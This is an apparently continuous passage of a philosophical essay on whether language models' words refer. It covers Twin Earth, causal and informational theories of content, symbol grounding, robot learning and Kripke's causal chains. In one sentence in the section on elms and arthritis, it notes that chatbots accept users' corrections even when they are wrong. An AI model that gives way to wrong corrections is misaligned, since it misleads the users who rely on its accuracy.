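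Putnam rejects the objection that "water" applied to any water-like liquid in 1750 and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. He considers someone who points to a glass and explains that the liquid in it is water. The speaker assumes that it is the same liquid as most of what people around them have called "water", and would withdraw the explanation if it turned out to be gin. To be water is then to be the same liquid as that stuff, and finding out whether a sample qualifies may take a great deal of research. An English speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 therefore wrongly took it to be the same liquid as the contents of Lake Michigan, a mistake that chemists could later correct without changing the word's meaning.

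This answer relies on more than the environment, because something must make chemical composition, rather than taste or use, the test of whether two samples are the same liquid. If similar taste and use were enough, XYZ would be water. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam was no longer entitled to his verdict that XYZ isn't water once he distanced himself from Saul Kripke's view that natural kinds have essences. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam (1982) was willing to translate the Twin Earth word as "water", with or without a footnote about XYZ, depending on why he was translating. That makes the difference in meaning less sharp than the 1975 story suggests. Reference still depends on more than what is in the head, because the footnote reports what is in the lakes.

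### The ant and the brain in a vat

Contact with the environment matters for reference even when there is no second substance that the word could refer to. In *Brains in a vat*, a chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam describes an ant that crawls across a patch of sand and by chance leaves a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would say the ant hasn't depicted Churchill, because it has never seen him or a picture of him and had no intention of drawing him. So resemblance isn't enough for reference.

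The ant lacks both contact with Churchill and any intention to draw him, so the example can't show which of the two matters. Putnam's other example separates them better. He imagines brains that have always lived in a vat of nutrients, wired to a computer that gives them the experiences of ordinary life. The computer came about by accident, so it wasn't built by a programmer who had seen trees. A brain in the vat has thoughts that feel just like ours, including one it would express as "there is a tree". Putnam argues that its word "tree" doesn't refer to trees, because trees have had no part in how it uses the word. At most the word refers to whatever in the computer produces its experiences of trees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls the principle behind this a "causal constraint", meaning that a term refers to an object only if an appropriate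 causal connection links the two.

Putnam used the constraint to argue that we can't be brains in a vat. If such a brain says "I am a brain in a vat", it says something false, because its word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats. Kirk Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, objects that Putnam's account, together with his other assumptions, implies that we can't know what we mean or think, and that repairing this fault undermines his argument for the causal theory. The constraint is therefore less secure than the verdict about the ant. It is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify which connections are "appropriate".

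A text-trained language model is better off than the brain in the vat in one respect, since many of the people who wrote its training text had seen trees. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) points out that the strings a model receives have histories, and that these histories can connect words to things even if the model has no access to them. This is a response to Bender and Koller's octopus argument, which treats a model's input as bare form.

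### Two models with the same weights

Suppose that Earth and Twin Earth each collect everything people wrote in English before 1750, and that the two collections are identical. (Later books would differ because they give different chemical formulas for water.) An engineer on each planet trains a language model on the local collection, using the same design, the same starting values and the texts in the same order. Training is arithmetic, so both models end up with the same parameters. They match more closely than Putnam's Oscars could, because two files of numbers can be exactly alike, whereas a human body is mostly water and Oscar₂'s would be mostly XYZ.

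Both models output "water" when asked what fills the lakes. An externalist who grants that the models' words refer at all will say that the Earth model's word refers to H₂O and the Twin Earth model's to XYZ, because those are the liquids that the writers of the two collections drank and sailed on. If each model then produces the sentence "This glass contains water" about a glass of XYZ, the Earth model's sentence is false and the Twin Earth model's is true, although the same calculation produced both. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss Twin Earth only for human speakers, but they argue that the same kind of history may be enough to make a model's words refer. They don't claim to have proved this, because they think the answer depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers.

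An internalist holds that the two models mean the same thing because everything inside them is the same. On one version, both words mean something like "the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes", which is true of either liquid, so both sentences about the glass are true. On a more cautious version, the referents differ but the models share a narrow content, a rule that determines the referent from the surroundings. The rule picks out H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. The more cautious internalist accepts that the weights alone don't fix reference, and disagrees with the externalist mainly over how much of meaning the weights fix.

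A third model makes the internalist's position harder to hold. Suppose a machine typing letters at random happened to produce the same text, and somebody trained a model on it. The weights would again be identical. By Putnam's standard, this model's "water" refers to nothing, like the ant's line in the sand, though its answers about lakes would be just as useful. The first internalist must say that the word means the same as it does in the other two models, even though no liquid played any part in producing the text. If that seems wrong, meaning depends on something outside the weights.

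The three models also bear on Søgaard's objection that, if reference depended on post-training, two models with the same parameters could differ in whether they refer. An externalist already accepts differences of this kind between the Oscars, so the objection only works against someone who isn't an externalist. And if the externalist is right, no probe could tell the three models apart, because their activations are identical and they differ only in the history of the text.

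### What a state reliably varies with

Twin Earth suggests that the surroundings matter without specifying which of a state's many connections to them counts. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske proposed that content is based on information, and that a state carries information about whatever it reliably varies with. The rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age in this sense. On his strict definition, a state S carries the information that something is F only if

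P(F | S) = 1,

where the probability of F would be less than 1 without S. A looser measure is the mutual information between the state and some variable X,

I(S; X) = H(X) − H(X | S).

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | S) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know S.

A hypothetical system watches a field through a camera and has an internal state C that is either active or inactive. Over 100 sightings, the system behaves as follows.

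| In the field | Sightings | Sightings with C active |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 50 | 50 |
| Horse by day | 40 | 0 |
| Horse at night | 10 | 10 |

Before we observe C, the chance that the animal is a cow is 0.5. When C is active, the chance rises to 50 out of 60, or 0.83. Observing C reduces the uncertainty about whether the animal is a cow from 1 bit to an average of 0.39 bits, so C carries 0.61 bits of information about it. C looks like a reasonable cow detector that sometimes wrongly activates for horses in the dark.

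### Cow, or cow-or-horse-at-night

The same figures better support reading C as "a cow, or a horse at night", because the animal is always one or the other when C is active. C carries 0.97 bits about whether the animal fits that description, which removes all the uncertainty. On Dretske's strict definition, C carries the information that there is a cow or a horse at night, but not that there is a cow. On this reading, however, C is right every time a horse activates it at night, so the system has made no mistakes.

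The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It also arose with the state that might have meant "either Paris". The problem occurs whatever the numbers are, because any state fits the complete list of things that trigger it at least as well as it fits anything else.

So a causal theorist has to say which causes determine a state's content and which only activate it. Dennis Stampe, who started the modern discussion in 1977, suggested counting only causes that operate under normal conditions. If daylight is normal, C means "cow", and its activation by horses at night is an error. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa set out the objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. C might instead mean "cow in daylight", or it might mean "cow" by day and "cow or horse" at night, since the theory doesn't require a state to mean the same thing at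 night as by day. Others, including Dretske, appealed instead to what selection or learning shaped a state to do, an approach that belongs with the training history of language models.

### Dog, light or "dog"

Even a solution to the disjunction problem that excluded foxes and horses would leave open which link in the causal chain a brain state is about. A dog reflects light, the light makes a pattern on the retina, and the pattern causes a state in the observer's brain. That state varies with each link, so it could be about the dog, the light or the pattern. Considering only normal conditions doesn't settle which, because the light is there in normal conditions too.

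Information theory makes this distance problem worse. If the dog affects the state only by way of the light, then

I(dog; state) ≤ I(light; state),

because the light can't pass on anything about the dog that it doesn't contain. The inequality holds for every link. A rule that says a state is about whatever it carries most information about will never choose the dog over the light, except in a tie.

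For a language model, the causal chain runs from dogs to people, from people to the string "dog", and from the string to the model's activations. The last step is pure calculation, so the text completely determines the activations. The earlier steps are less reliable, since people also write "dog" in novels, in accounts of dreams and when they mean hot dogs. By any measure of information, then, the activations are about text. Adams and Aizawa list the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" among the causes that a theory must exclude, because it can make a person think of dogs when no dog is around. Such causes are a side issue for people, but they account for nearly everything that activates a dog state in a model that takes in only text.

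Many states in a language model respond to more than one string, perhaps to "dog", "hound" and a description of something that barks. Such a state isn't about the string "dog" in particular, but it could still be about the whole set of strings that activate it, so the distance problem has turned back into the disjunction problem. Some philosophers add the missing constraint by bringing in a second speaker who responds to the same object, an idea that belongs with accounts of shared use.

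### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor offered his own solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in 1990. On this theory C means "cow" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that cows cause C.
2. Anything else that causes C does so only because cows do, and cows don't depend on it in the same way.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, and isn't a matter of what came first.

Horses at night set off C because the system mistakes them for cows. If cows stopped setting it off, horses would stop too, but better lighting could stop horses from setting it off without affecting cows. Because the dependence runs only one way, C means "cow" and its responses to horses are errors. The same reasoning applies to the Fido question, which makes people think of dogs only because dogs themselves can. Fodor needed the third condition to rule out cases like salivation in Pavlov's dogs, which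 doesn't mean "food" even though the dogs salivated at a bell only because food had made them salivate first.

Fodor's theory handles ordinary mistakes correctly but has trouble with several kinds of cause. As Adams and Aizawa pointed out in 1994, an electrode in the right place could trigger the brain state that cows normally trigger, whether or not cows could. Researchers can do something similar to a language model by writing numbers directly into its activations. Substances that nobody can tell apart are also a problem. Before chemists could distinguish the minerals jadeite and nephrite, anything that stopped one from causing thoughts of jade would have stopped the other, so neither causal link depended on the other in the one-way fashion that Fodor requires. The same is true of H₂O and XYZ, so his conditions don't yield Putnam's conclusion about the Oscars.

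Critics also ask why horses' power to activate some bundle of neurons should depend on cows. The natural answer, that the bundle means "cow" and we mistake horses for cows, uses the meaning the theory was supposed to explain. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that Fodor can't restrict himself to hypothetical cases where his conditions hold, and must show that the laws governing actual thinkers have the required pattern.

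Fodor's conditions count against a text-only model's internal states referring to dogs. If only the string "dog" activates a state, dogs affect that state through people who write the word. If the string stopped activating the state, dogs would lose their influence on it. If English speakers started calling dogs "wugs", dogs would also lose their influence, but the string "dog" would still activate the state. The influence of dogs therefore depends on the influence of the string, but not vice versa, so by Fodor's conditions the state means the word. If many strings activate a state, no single cause is fundamental, and his conditions assign the state no meaning. Fodor discussed a version of this difficulty for perception, with retinal patterns in place of words.

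A defender might reply that the string came to activate the state only because dogs had led people to write about them. That is true, but the third condition excludes dependence through history. In a finished model with fixed weights, the string would still activate the state if every dog disappeared tomorrow. Anyone who claims that the model's states are about dogs has to accept historical dependence, as Putnam did for "water", and then explain why Pavlov's bell is different. Frances Egan was more pessimistic about the whole programme. In a comment on the Brains Blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, she wrote that neither informational nor teleological accounts pick out the determinate content that we take mental representations to have.

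### Armstrong's empirical test

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed measuring how well particular symbols are grounded instead of asking how symbols could be grounded in theory. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018), he defined a variable X inside an agent as a symbol for a variable x in the world, relative to a set of environments E, if and only if knowing X lets you predict x well within E. High mutual information between X and x, or low uncertainty about x given X, would show this. He included the environments because people who deny that a thermostat understands temperature usually argue by describing a situation in which its reading is wrong.

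Under Armstrong's definition, some disjunctions leave nothing to decide. If a network is trained to separate pictures of black cats from pictures of white dogs, its output is equally a symbol for "cat" and for "black", and he holds that the choice between them has no real meaning within the training environment. A white cat or a black dog would distinguish the two.

This is good practical advice, but it doesn't explain why C is wrong when it responds to a horse. The 100 sightings already include horses at night, and over those sightings C predicts "cow or horse at night" better than it predicts "cow". Adding environments lengthens the list of things C correlates with, but it doesn't make any of them an error. Armstrong can say that C is a poor symbol for "cow" and a good one for the longer list. To say that C was wrong about the horse, he would have to decide beforehand that it was supposed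 to indicate cows, because correlation doesn't determine what C is supposed to indicate.

Armstrong addresses the distance problem in *Syntax vs semantics: alarm better example than thermostat* (2019). An alarm on a greenhouse door goes off when the door opens and breaks a circuit. A burglar can climb through a window without setting it off, and the wind can blow the door open when nobody is there. The alarm therefore tracks the circuit much more closely than it tracks intruders, and Armstrong concludes that if it means anything, it means something about the circuit. A heat camera detects intruders better than the alarm until someone paints over the lens. A human guard is harder to fool, and a determined person with money, extra cameras and onlookers is harder still.

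Dretske's definition misses a determined guard's ability to switch from one source of evidence to another, which may let the guard's belief follow the intruder across more situations than it follows any one camera or wire. But the inequality for the dog and the light still applies if we treat all the guard's evidence as one link in the chain, so the belief can't carry more information about the intruder than about that evidence as a whole. Choosing the intruder as what the belief is about means preferring a simple cause to an enormous list of possible patterns of evidence, which is close to Lewis's appeal to naturalness. A text-only model resembles the alarm more than the guard. If a prompt falsely states that a dog is in the room, the model's state is the same as if the statement were true, and the model can't go and look.

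In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) turns from single symbols to whole texts. He imagines a detailed encyclopaedia in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. A short bilingual text would let us read it and learn a huge amount about the world. A random text of the same length could also be "translated" into an encyclopaedia, but only with a key that contained all the facts itself. The short bilingual text is enough only because the author's symbols and the reader's were connected to the same world. Armstrong describes the encyclopaedia as having lost its grounding, but an externalist would say that its words still refer and that we have only lost the ability to read them.

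In the same post he predicted that the GPT series would level off near human ability, because a model could imitate human writing without modelling physics, and nothing in text prediction would push it further. He thought reinforcement learning and human ranking of outputs might push models further. Developers now routinely use both in post-training, so the progress of later models doesn't directly test his claim about text prediction alone.

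The 2020 version of the proposal also makes grounding depend on an observer. Armstrong gives the example of someone who feels fear and disgust together only when cold. An observer who labels that combination "cold" can predict the temperature from it, and will judge the person's symbol for cold to be well grounded, even if the person has no such symbol. The label is useful for inferring the temperature from another mind, or from a language model's activations. But because the observer supplied it, this predictive test can't show that the state had intrinsic meaning.

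## What cameras, sensors and bodies add

A model connected to a camera can check whether there is a dog in the room, unlike a text-only model. Harnad's solution to the symbol grounding problem starts from this kind of sensory contact with the world and builds up in steps, using horses as an example.

A horse casts a pattern of light on the retina, which Harnad calls a sensory projection. The brain forms an iconic representation of this pattern, an analogue copy that preserves its shape. The brain can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are by superimposing their icons and registering how far they differ, without knowing what a horse is. Calling the animal a horse rather than a mule is harder, because icons of horses blend continuously into icons of mules. To do this, the learner needs a categorical representation, the output of a detector that keeps only the features that reliably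 separate horses from whatever they might be confused with. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features if it received icons along with feedback about their names. The name "horse" is then attached to the detector's output.

New names come from combining old ones. If "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, "zebra" can be defined in words as a horse with stripes, and someone who knows the definition could recognise the first zebra they see. Harnad thought the rest of the language could inherit its grounding in the same way.

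Harnad thought that a detector with a name attached doesn't yet mean anything. He wrote that an icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and that a set of named categories is "just an inert taxonomy". In his view, the names acquire meaning when they combine into propositions within a system that meets two conditions. It must fit the formal definition of a symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. A program that tags photographs with "horse" meets neither condition. Harnad conceded that even a system that met both might lack subjective meaning, but he thought meeting them was as close as anyone could get.

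In his 1990 paper, Harnad covered motor skills only in a footnote, assuming that what held for the senses would also hold for movement. He has since made them central. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2025) distinguishes a purely verbal Turing test from a robotic one, in which a machine must interact with objects, as well as converse, the way people do. He classes language models as candidates for the verbal test only, and holds that grounding needs the robotic capacity, including motor skills.

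### Whether the solution assumes what it should explain

Harnad's detector learns from feedback about names, and somebody has to supply it. If a trainer tells the network which icons are horses, what the network learns depends partly on the trainer's understanding of "horse". In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), a review of fifteen years of proposals, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi proposed a test that rules out this kind of dependence. Under their "zero semantical commitment condition", a solution may not build meanings into the agent at the start or let someone who already has meanings supply them from outside. The agent may use its own capacities, such as computation and perception. Taddeo and Floridi concluded that none of the proposals they reviewed passed, including Harnad's.

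The test rightly fails a system that relies on an engineer's table linking the symbol "red" to a range of camera readings, because the table only records what "red" means to the engineer. But read strictly, the test would also fail children. A child cannot discover from horses alone that English speakers call them "horses". That name is a convention, so the child has to learn it from people who already use it.

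The test seems fairer if we apply it separately to sorting things and to naming them. A learner that can sort horses from mules without help has not borrowed the categories, even if it borrows the labels. A network that learns both sorting and naming from a trainer's labels has borrowed more, but it must still find the visual features that separate the two animals, because the labels don't contain them. Taddeo and Floridi later proposed their own solution, in which an agent's first meanings come from its actions.

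### A recorder of whole lives

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that sensors aren't enough for grounding, however rich their data. In the 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they imagine a brain implant called a sensorigraph, which records everything its wearer senses and every movement the wearer makes, including speech and writing. Surgeons fit it to millions of newborns. Engineers then cut the recordings into chunks of perhaps five seconds and train a neural network, the S-model, to predict each chunk from the ones before it. Given a snippet of someone's recording, the S-model can continue it indefinitely, and nobody can tell the result from a recording of a real life.

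The S-model's word "football" would have as much sensorimotor grounding as a word can have. But the model's training would resemble a language model's, since both learn to predict the next item in a record of other people's dealings with the world, without ever kicking a ball themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensorimotor grounding doesn't imply referential grounding, and that lacking it doesn't rule out referential grounding in a language model.

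They grant that the S-model has more information available to it. Sensory signals often mirror the structure of the things that cause them, whereas text contains only what people put into words. But they treat this as a difference of degree, and place text-only models, image-and-text models and the S-model at different points on one scale.

The thought experiment is persuasive about sufficiency, but the S-model's distance from the world can't fully explain why its states would fail to refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that indirect causal links, running through other people, can support reference. If the S-model's states fail to refer, it must be because they lack something else the theory requires, a history that selected them for carrying information about the world. Someone who rejects that requirement could reply that the S-model's states are about footballs.

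The S-model also presents a problem for Harnad. Suppose engineers connect its predicted movements to a robot body and feed the robot's sensations back in. It might walk about, pick up apples and answer questions about them. Harnad's behavioural test concerns what a system can do, so the S-model would now pass, although its parameters had not changed. If its words refer only now, adding a body has given reference to internal states that are otherwise the same. On an account based on training history, adding the body would make no such difference, at least until the robot began to learn from what happened to it.

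### Direct and indirect grounding

Harnad's *Vector Grounding?* (2023) replies to Coelho Mollo and Millière's abstract without discussing the sensorigraph. In it, an anonymous correspondent proposes that language models are grounded indirectly, in other people's experience, much as a blind person learns about colour from the sighted. Harnad agrees that most words are grounded indirectly, but he holds that the small set of words from which a person could learn the rest of a dictionary must be grounded directly. He defines direct grounding as the ability to recognise and manipulate a word's referents. For example, "apple" is directly grounded for someone who can pick out apples and handle them.

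On this view, blind people ground what they hear in their own experience of touch, hearing and movement, rather than in the speaker's visual experience. This gives them enough grounded words to understand the description. Harnad says the same of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy. A language model has no words grounded in this way, so Harnad holds that its output means something to its readers but nothing to the model. He would reconsider if the model were also an autonomous robot with abilities close to a person's.

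The comparison with blind people counts against the correspondent, because it shows how testimony can extend what someone already understands but gives no example of a speaker who learned every word from testimony. It is less clearly a problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière, because they and Harnad disagree about what needs explaining. Harnad writes that he doesn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" means, and asks what would make words mean something to the system that uses them. Coelho Mollo and Millière set understanding aside and ask what the system's states are about.

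Harnad's requirement looks too strong as a condition for reference alone. If an illness left a woman able to think but unable to see, feel or move, she could no longer recognise or manipulate an apple, yet her thoughts about apples would surely still be about them. Harnad could reasonably reply that her past abilities are what count, but grounding would then depend partly on history, as Coelho Mollo and Millière already hold.

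The circularity objection is also weaker when applied to reference. A dictionary defines words only with other words, but it was written by lexicographers who had eaten apples, so its entry for "apple" has a causal connection to the fruit. That connection doesn't help a learner find out what the word means, but it may still matter to what the word refers to.

### What a child's camera can teach a network

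In *Grounded Language Acquisition through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University built a small counterpart to the sensorigraph. They used video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of recordings covered about 1 per cent of his waking life over that period and yielded some 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly things adults said to him.

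Their network had one part that turned a frame f into a vector and another that turned an utterance u into a vector. It learned by contrast. In each batch, training raised the similarity s between a frame and the utterance that went with it, and lowered its similarity to the others. The method treats the problem as picking the right utterance from the batch, with probability

P(u_i | f_i) = exp(s(f_i, u_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s(f_i, u_j)/τ),

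where τ is a number that controls how sharply the choice favours the best match. A matching term picks the right frame for an utterance. Nobody told the network which word in the utterance named something in view, or where in the frame to look.

The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four frames, only one of which showed a ball. Across 22 categories, it chose the right frame 61.6 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. When they shuffled the utterances so that words and frames no longer matched, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, which shows that the network had learned from words and sights occurring together. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained in a similar way on 400 million captioned images, scored only a few points higher on the same test.

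The test frames came from the same child's recordings, and many therefore showed the same crib or ball that the network had trained on. The network's accuracy was 34.7 per cent on photographs of unfamiliar objects from 64 categories, shown against plain backgrounds, which is better than guessing but far short of a toddler's understanding of the words.

These results show that some links between words and what things look like can be learned from a modest amount of one child's experience, without built-in knowledge of language. In Marconi's terms, the network has some referential competence. It also meets part of Taddeo and Floridi's condition, because nobody labelled the frames for it, though the adults supplied the names. But the child's own movements selected the frames. He turned towards the ball and crawled after it, and his parents talked about what he was attending to. Nothing the network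 did could change which frame came next.

The distance problem arises again here, since the network's states could be about balls or about ball-like patterns of pixels. The network was trained only to match frames to utterances, and representing pixel patterns works as well for that as representing balls. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same objection to image input in general, arguing that a model needs the right learning history before its states can represent more than patterns among pixels. Many image-and-text models give even less reason to expect a change in what their words refer to, because their developers keep a trained language model's parameters fixed and train a small network to convert image vectors into a form the language model can use.

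### Tracing the link inside a model

The child-video study shows that a network can connect words with scenes but not how it does so. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch and looked for the connection inside them. They used CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children that includes notes on what was going on, for example that a child ran to the toy box. They gave every word two unrelated code numbers, one for speech and one for the notes. To the model, "book" in a note and "book" in speech were as different as any two words, so it had to learn the connection.

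The test used 100 common nouns that children learn early. For each noun the researchers wrote ten contexts, such as a note that a child asked for a new book, followed by the child saying "I love this". They measured how strongly the model expected the spoken word "book" next. Then they replaced "book" in the note with each of the other 99 nouns and measured again. The average difference is what they call the grounding information gain,

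G(v) = E[ log P(v spoken | v in the note) − log P(v spoken | u in the note) ],

where v is the noun being tested, u is a replacement, and the average runs over contexts and replacements. If the right note raised the probability of "book" from 0.02 to 0.08, for instance, the gain would be log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. A gain of zero would mean that the model ignored which object the note mentioned.

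Wu and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random starting points. Transformers, the design behind most language models, reliably showed a gain, and counts of which words occurred together couldn't fully explain it. To find where the link arises, the researchers measured how much each attention head contributed to a prediction. An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. They also read off the prediction the model would have made at each intermediate layer. Both methods pointed to the middle layers, where certain heads carry information from the note to the position where the model predicts the spoken word. In one example, a note mentions a picture of a horse and the speech breaks off after "my favorite animal is the". The researchers identified a single head, in the seventh layer, that carried "horse" to the point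 of prediction.

State-space models, which pass along a running summary instead of using attention, showed the same effect. LSTMs, an older design that also processes text in order and compresses it, did not. Wu and colleagues attribute the LSTMs' failure to this compression and to the lack of a way to look up an earlier item by its content. They had removed residual connections from some of the state-space models to make the comparison fairer.

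In this experiment, however, the "environment" consists of tokens. A transcriber saw the toy box and wrote a note, and the model connected one code number with another. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, that only links one representation to another. Giving each word two codes rules out a trivial match, but the model still has no access to the toy box itself. The LSTM fails to retrieve something from earlier in the text, and correcting that wouldn't give it access to the box either.

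Wu and colleagues then used conversations about photographs, first with captions as the environment and then with the photographs themselves. In the photograph version, a separate vision network with fixed parameters turned patches of each image into vectors. They chose a network trained only on images so that it couldn't supply information from captions. The same pattern appeared. The photograph result is better evidence because a photograph's pixels depend on what was in front of the lens, not on anyone's choice of words. It shows that a model's choice of a word can depend on visual information through an identifiable route. It doesn't settle whether the information at the start of that route is about a horse or about a picture of one.

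### From describing a sponge to picking one up

Robots can test their states against the world by acting, but much depends on how the language model is connected to the robot. Google's SayCan (2022) shows the looser arrangement. Its robot had a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". When someone reported a spilled drink, a language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step. A separate component, trained on robot experience, estimated how likely each skill was to succeed from where the robot stood. The system multiplied the two estimates for each skill, and the robot carried out the skill with the highest product. Suppose the language model gave 0.6 to picking up the sponge and 0.3 to finding one. With no sponge in reach, the chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. The products would then be 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot would look for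 a sponge.

The language model's parameters stayed the same whether or not the robot found a sponge. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model attached to a robot in this way gains no new power to refer just because another part of the system moves. That seems right about the language model but less obviously right about the whole robot, since the component that estimated success had learned from attempts to grasp things. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of an AI agent, if any, has the content, but leave the question open.

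Vision-language-action models join the two more closely. Developers take a model that already handles text and images and train it to produce a robot's movements from camera images and an instruction. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) represented each component of a movement as one of 256 numbers, which it predicted as if they were words. Most newer systems use a dedicated part of the network to generate smooth movements. Training changes parameters that the model also uses for language and vision, so learning to grasp a sponge can alter the internal states that the word "sponge" activates.

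Most of the training data consist of demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task while it records images, joint positions and movements. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes thousands of hours of such recordings, collected over a year and combined with text, images and video from other sources. The robotics company Physical Intelligence used a similar mixture for its model π0.5 (2025). It included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots doing housework, but more than 97 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other robots and the web. The finished robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

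Coelho Mollo and Millière regard Gemini Robotics and the π models as different in kind from a language model with a body attached. They argue that at least some of these models' internal states survive training because they help the robot choose actions that bring about a certain result. This argument fits some training methods better than others. When a model learns from demonstrations, the training program compares its predicted movement with the human operator's, and doesn't check whether the sponge ended up in the robot's hand. In this respect the model is like the S-model, which also learned to continue recordings of human behaviour. Success affects training only indirectly, through developers' preference for keeping demonstrations that worked.

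Physical Intelligence went further in a paper subtitled *a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), where VLA stands for vision-language-action model. Its robots attempted tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, while people marked the attempts as successes or failures and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned to estimate from the camera images how far the robot was from finishing. Actions that brought the robot closer to success than expected counted as good, and further training taught the model to tell good actions from bad and to produce the good ones. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failures. People still decided what counted as success, but whether a box held together was a physical fact that didn't depend on their decision.

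This kind of learning bears on the distance problem, which neither text nor images resolved. A robot's state for a sponge still carries at least as much information about the pixels as about the sponge. However, the robot has to grasp the same sponge in sunlight and lamplight and from different sides. The pixels differ each time, but in every successful attempt the hand closes where the sponge is. We therefore have to mention the sponge to explain why training kept the state, whereas we could explain how a network matched frames to utterances by mentioning only the pixels.

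The argument applies only to things the robot interacts with. A robot that has wiped a thousand tables has learned nothing from doing so about Paris, uranium or last year's election, and its words for these come from the same text as a chatbot's. On Harnad's account, it could build such words from the ones it has grounded by handling things, but wiping tables seems unlikely to ground the abstract words that Goulet and colleagues found at the core of their dictionaries. Most people have never seen uranium either, and they talk about it by relying on other speakers.

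## Reference inherited from a community of speakers

Someone who has only heard the word "uranium" can still ask what uranium costs. Saul Kripke explained how this is possible in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), first for people's names and then for words such as "gold". He argued that what a name refers to depends on the name's history. He was opposing the view, which he attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it.

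### From a naming to a stranger's use

A name's history begins when someone fixes its reference. Parents do this by naming the baby in front of them. Someone can also do it with a description. In Kripke's example, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet disturbing the orbits of others. A name then spreads as people talk. A woman who hears of Richard Feynman in the marketplace may know only that he is a famous physicist. She couldn't tell him from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann, and she may have forgotten who mentioned him. She still refers to Feynman, because her use of the name leads back through other speakers to him.

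Kripke requires only that a speaker, when she learns a name, intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition, so his "Napoleon" doesn't refer to the emperor.

Kripke offered this as a picture, not a set of exact conditions, and the philosopher Gareth Evans found a case that doesn't fit it. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he heard and applied the name to the island. He meant to use it as his sources did, yet it now refers to the island. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it, and for "Madagascar" that source is now the island.

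### Elms, beeches and arthritis

Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. If he had called an elm a beech, he would have been wrong, so "beech" must have referred to beeches even when he used it. He explained this by the "division of linguistic labour". Some members of a community can tell the trees apart, and everyone else uses the words for whatever those experts would count as elms and beeches. Putnam thought ordinary speakers must still know a few stereotypical facts about a kind of thing, such as that tigers have stripes, before others will count them as having learned the word for it.

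Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). He imagines a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that it affects his wrists and fingers. The man tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge then supposes that the man's body and experiences had been the same, but that everyone around him used "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh. In that community, the man would have said something true. He would also have had a different belief, because the word he learned there doesn't mean arthritis. The way other people use a word may therefore affect what a person thinks as well as what their words mean.

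Burge's patient must treat other people's use of the word as the standard for his own, though he need not understand the word fully. He shows that he does so by accepting the doctor's correction.

A language model easily meets Putnam's demand for stereotypical facts. It can usually describe how the leaves of elms and beeches differ, which many speakers can't. It is harder to tell whether a model defers to anyone. Chatbots accept users' corrections, but sometimes even when the corrections are wrong, so this isn't good evidence that a model treats expert usage as its standard. Kripke's condition is harder still to apply, because it requires an intention.

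### Luke and the language model

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this tradition to language models, using the example of a student named Luke. Luke first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano in a one-sentence article, where he reads that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved it. Luke then texts a friend that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. His text is false, which shows that his "Peano" refers to Peano, although he has no way of telling the two men apart. If the name referred to whoever fits his only substantial belief, it would refer to Gödel and the text would be true.

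Suppose a language model is trained on the same article and produces the same false sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the history of the name can fix what the model's "Peano" refers to, although the model has no access to that history. Luke has no access to it either, and he wrongly thinks it leads to the man who proved incompleteness.

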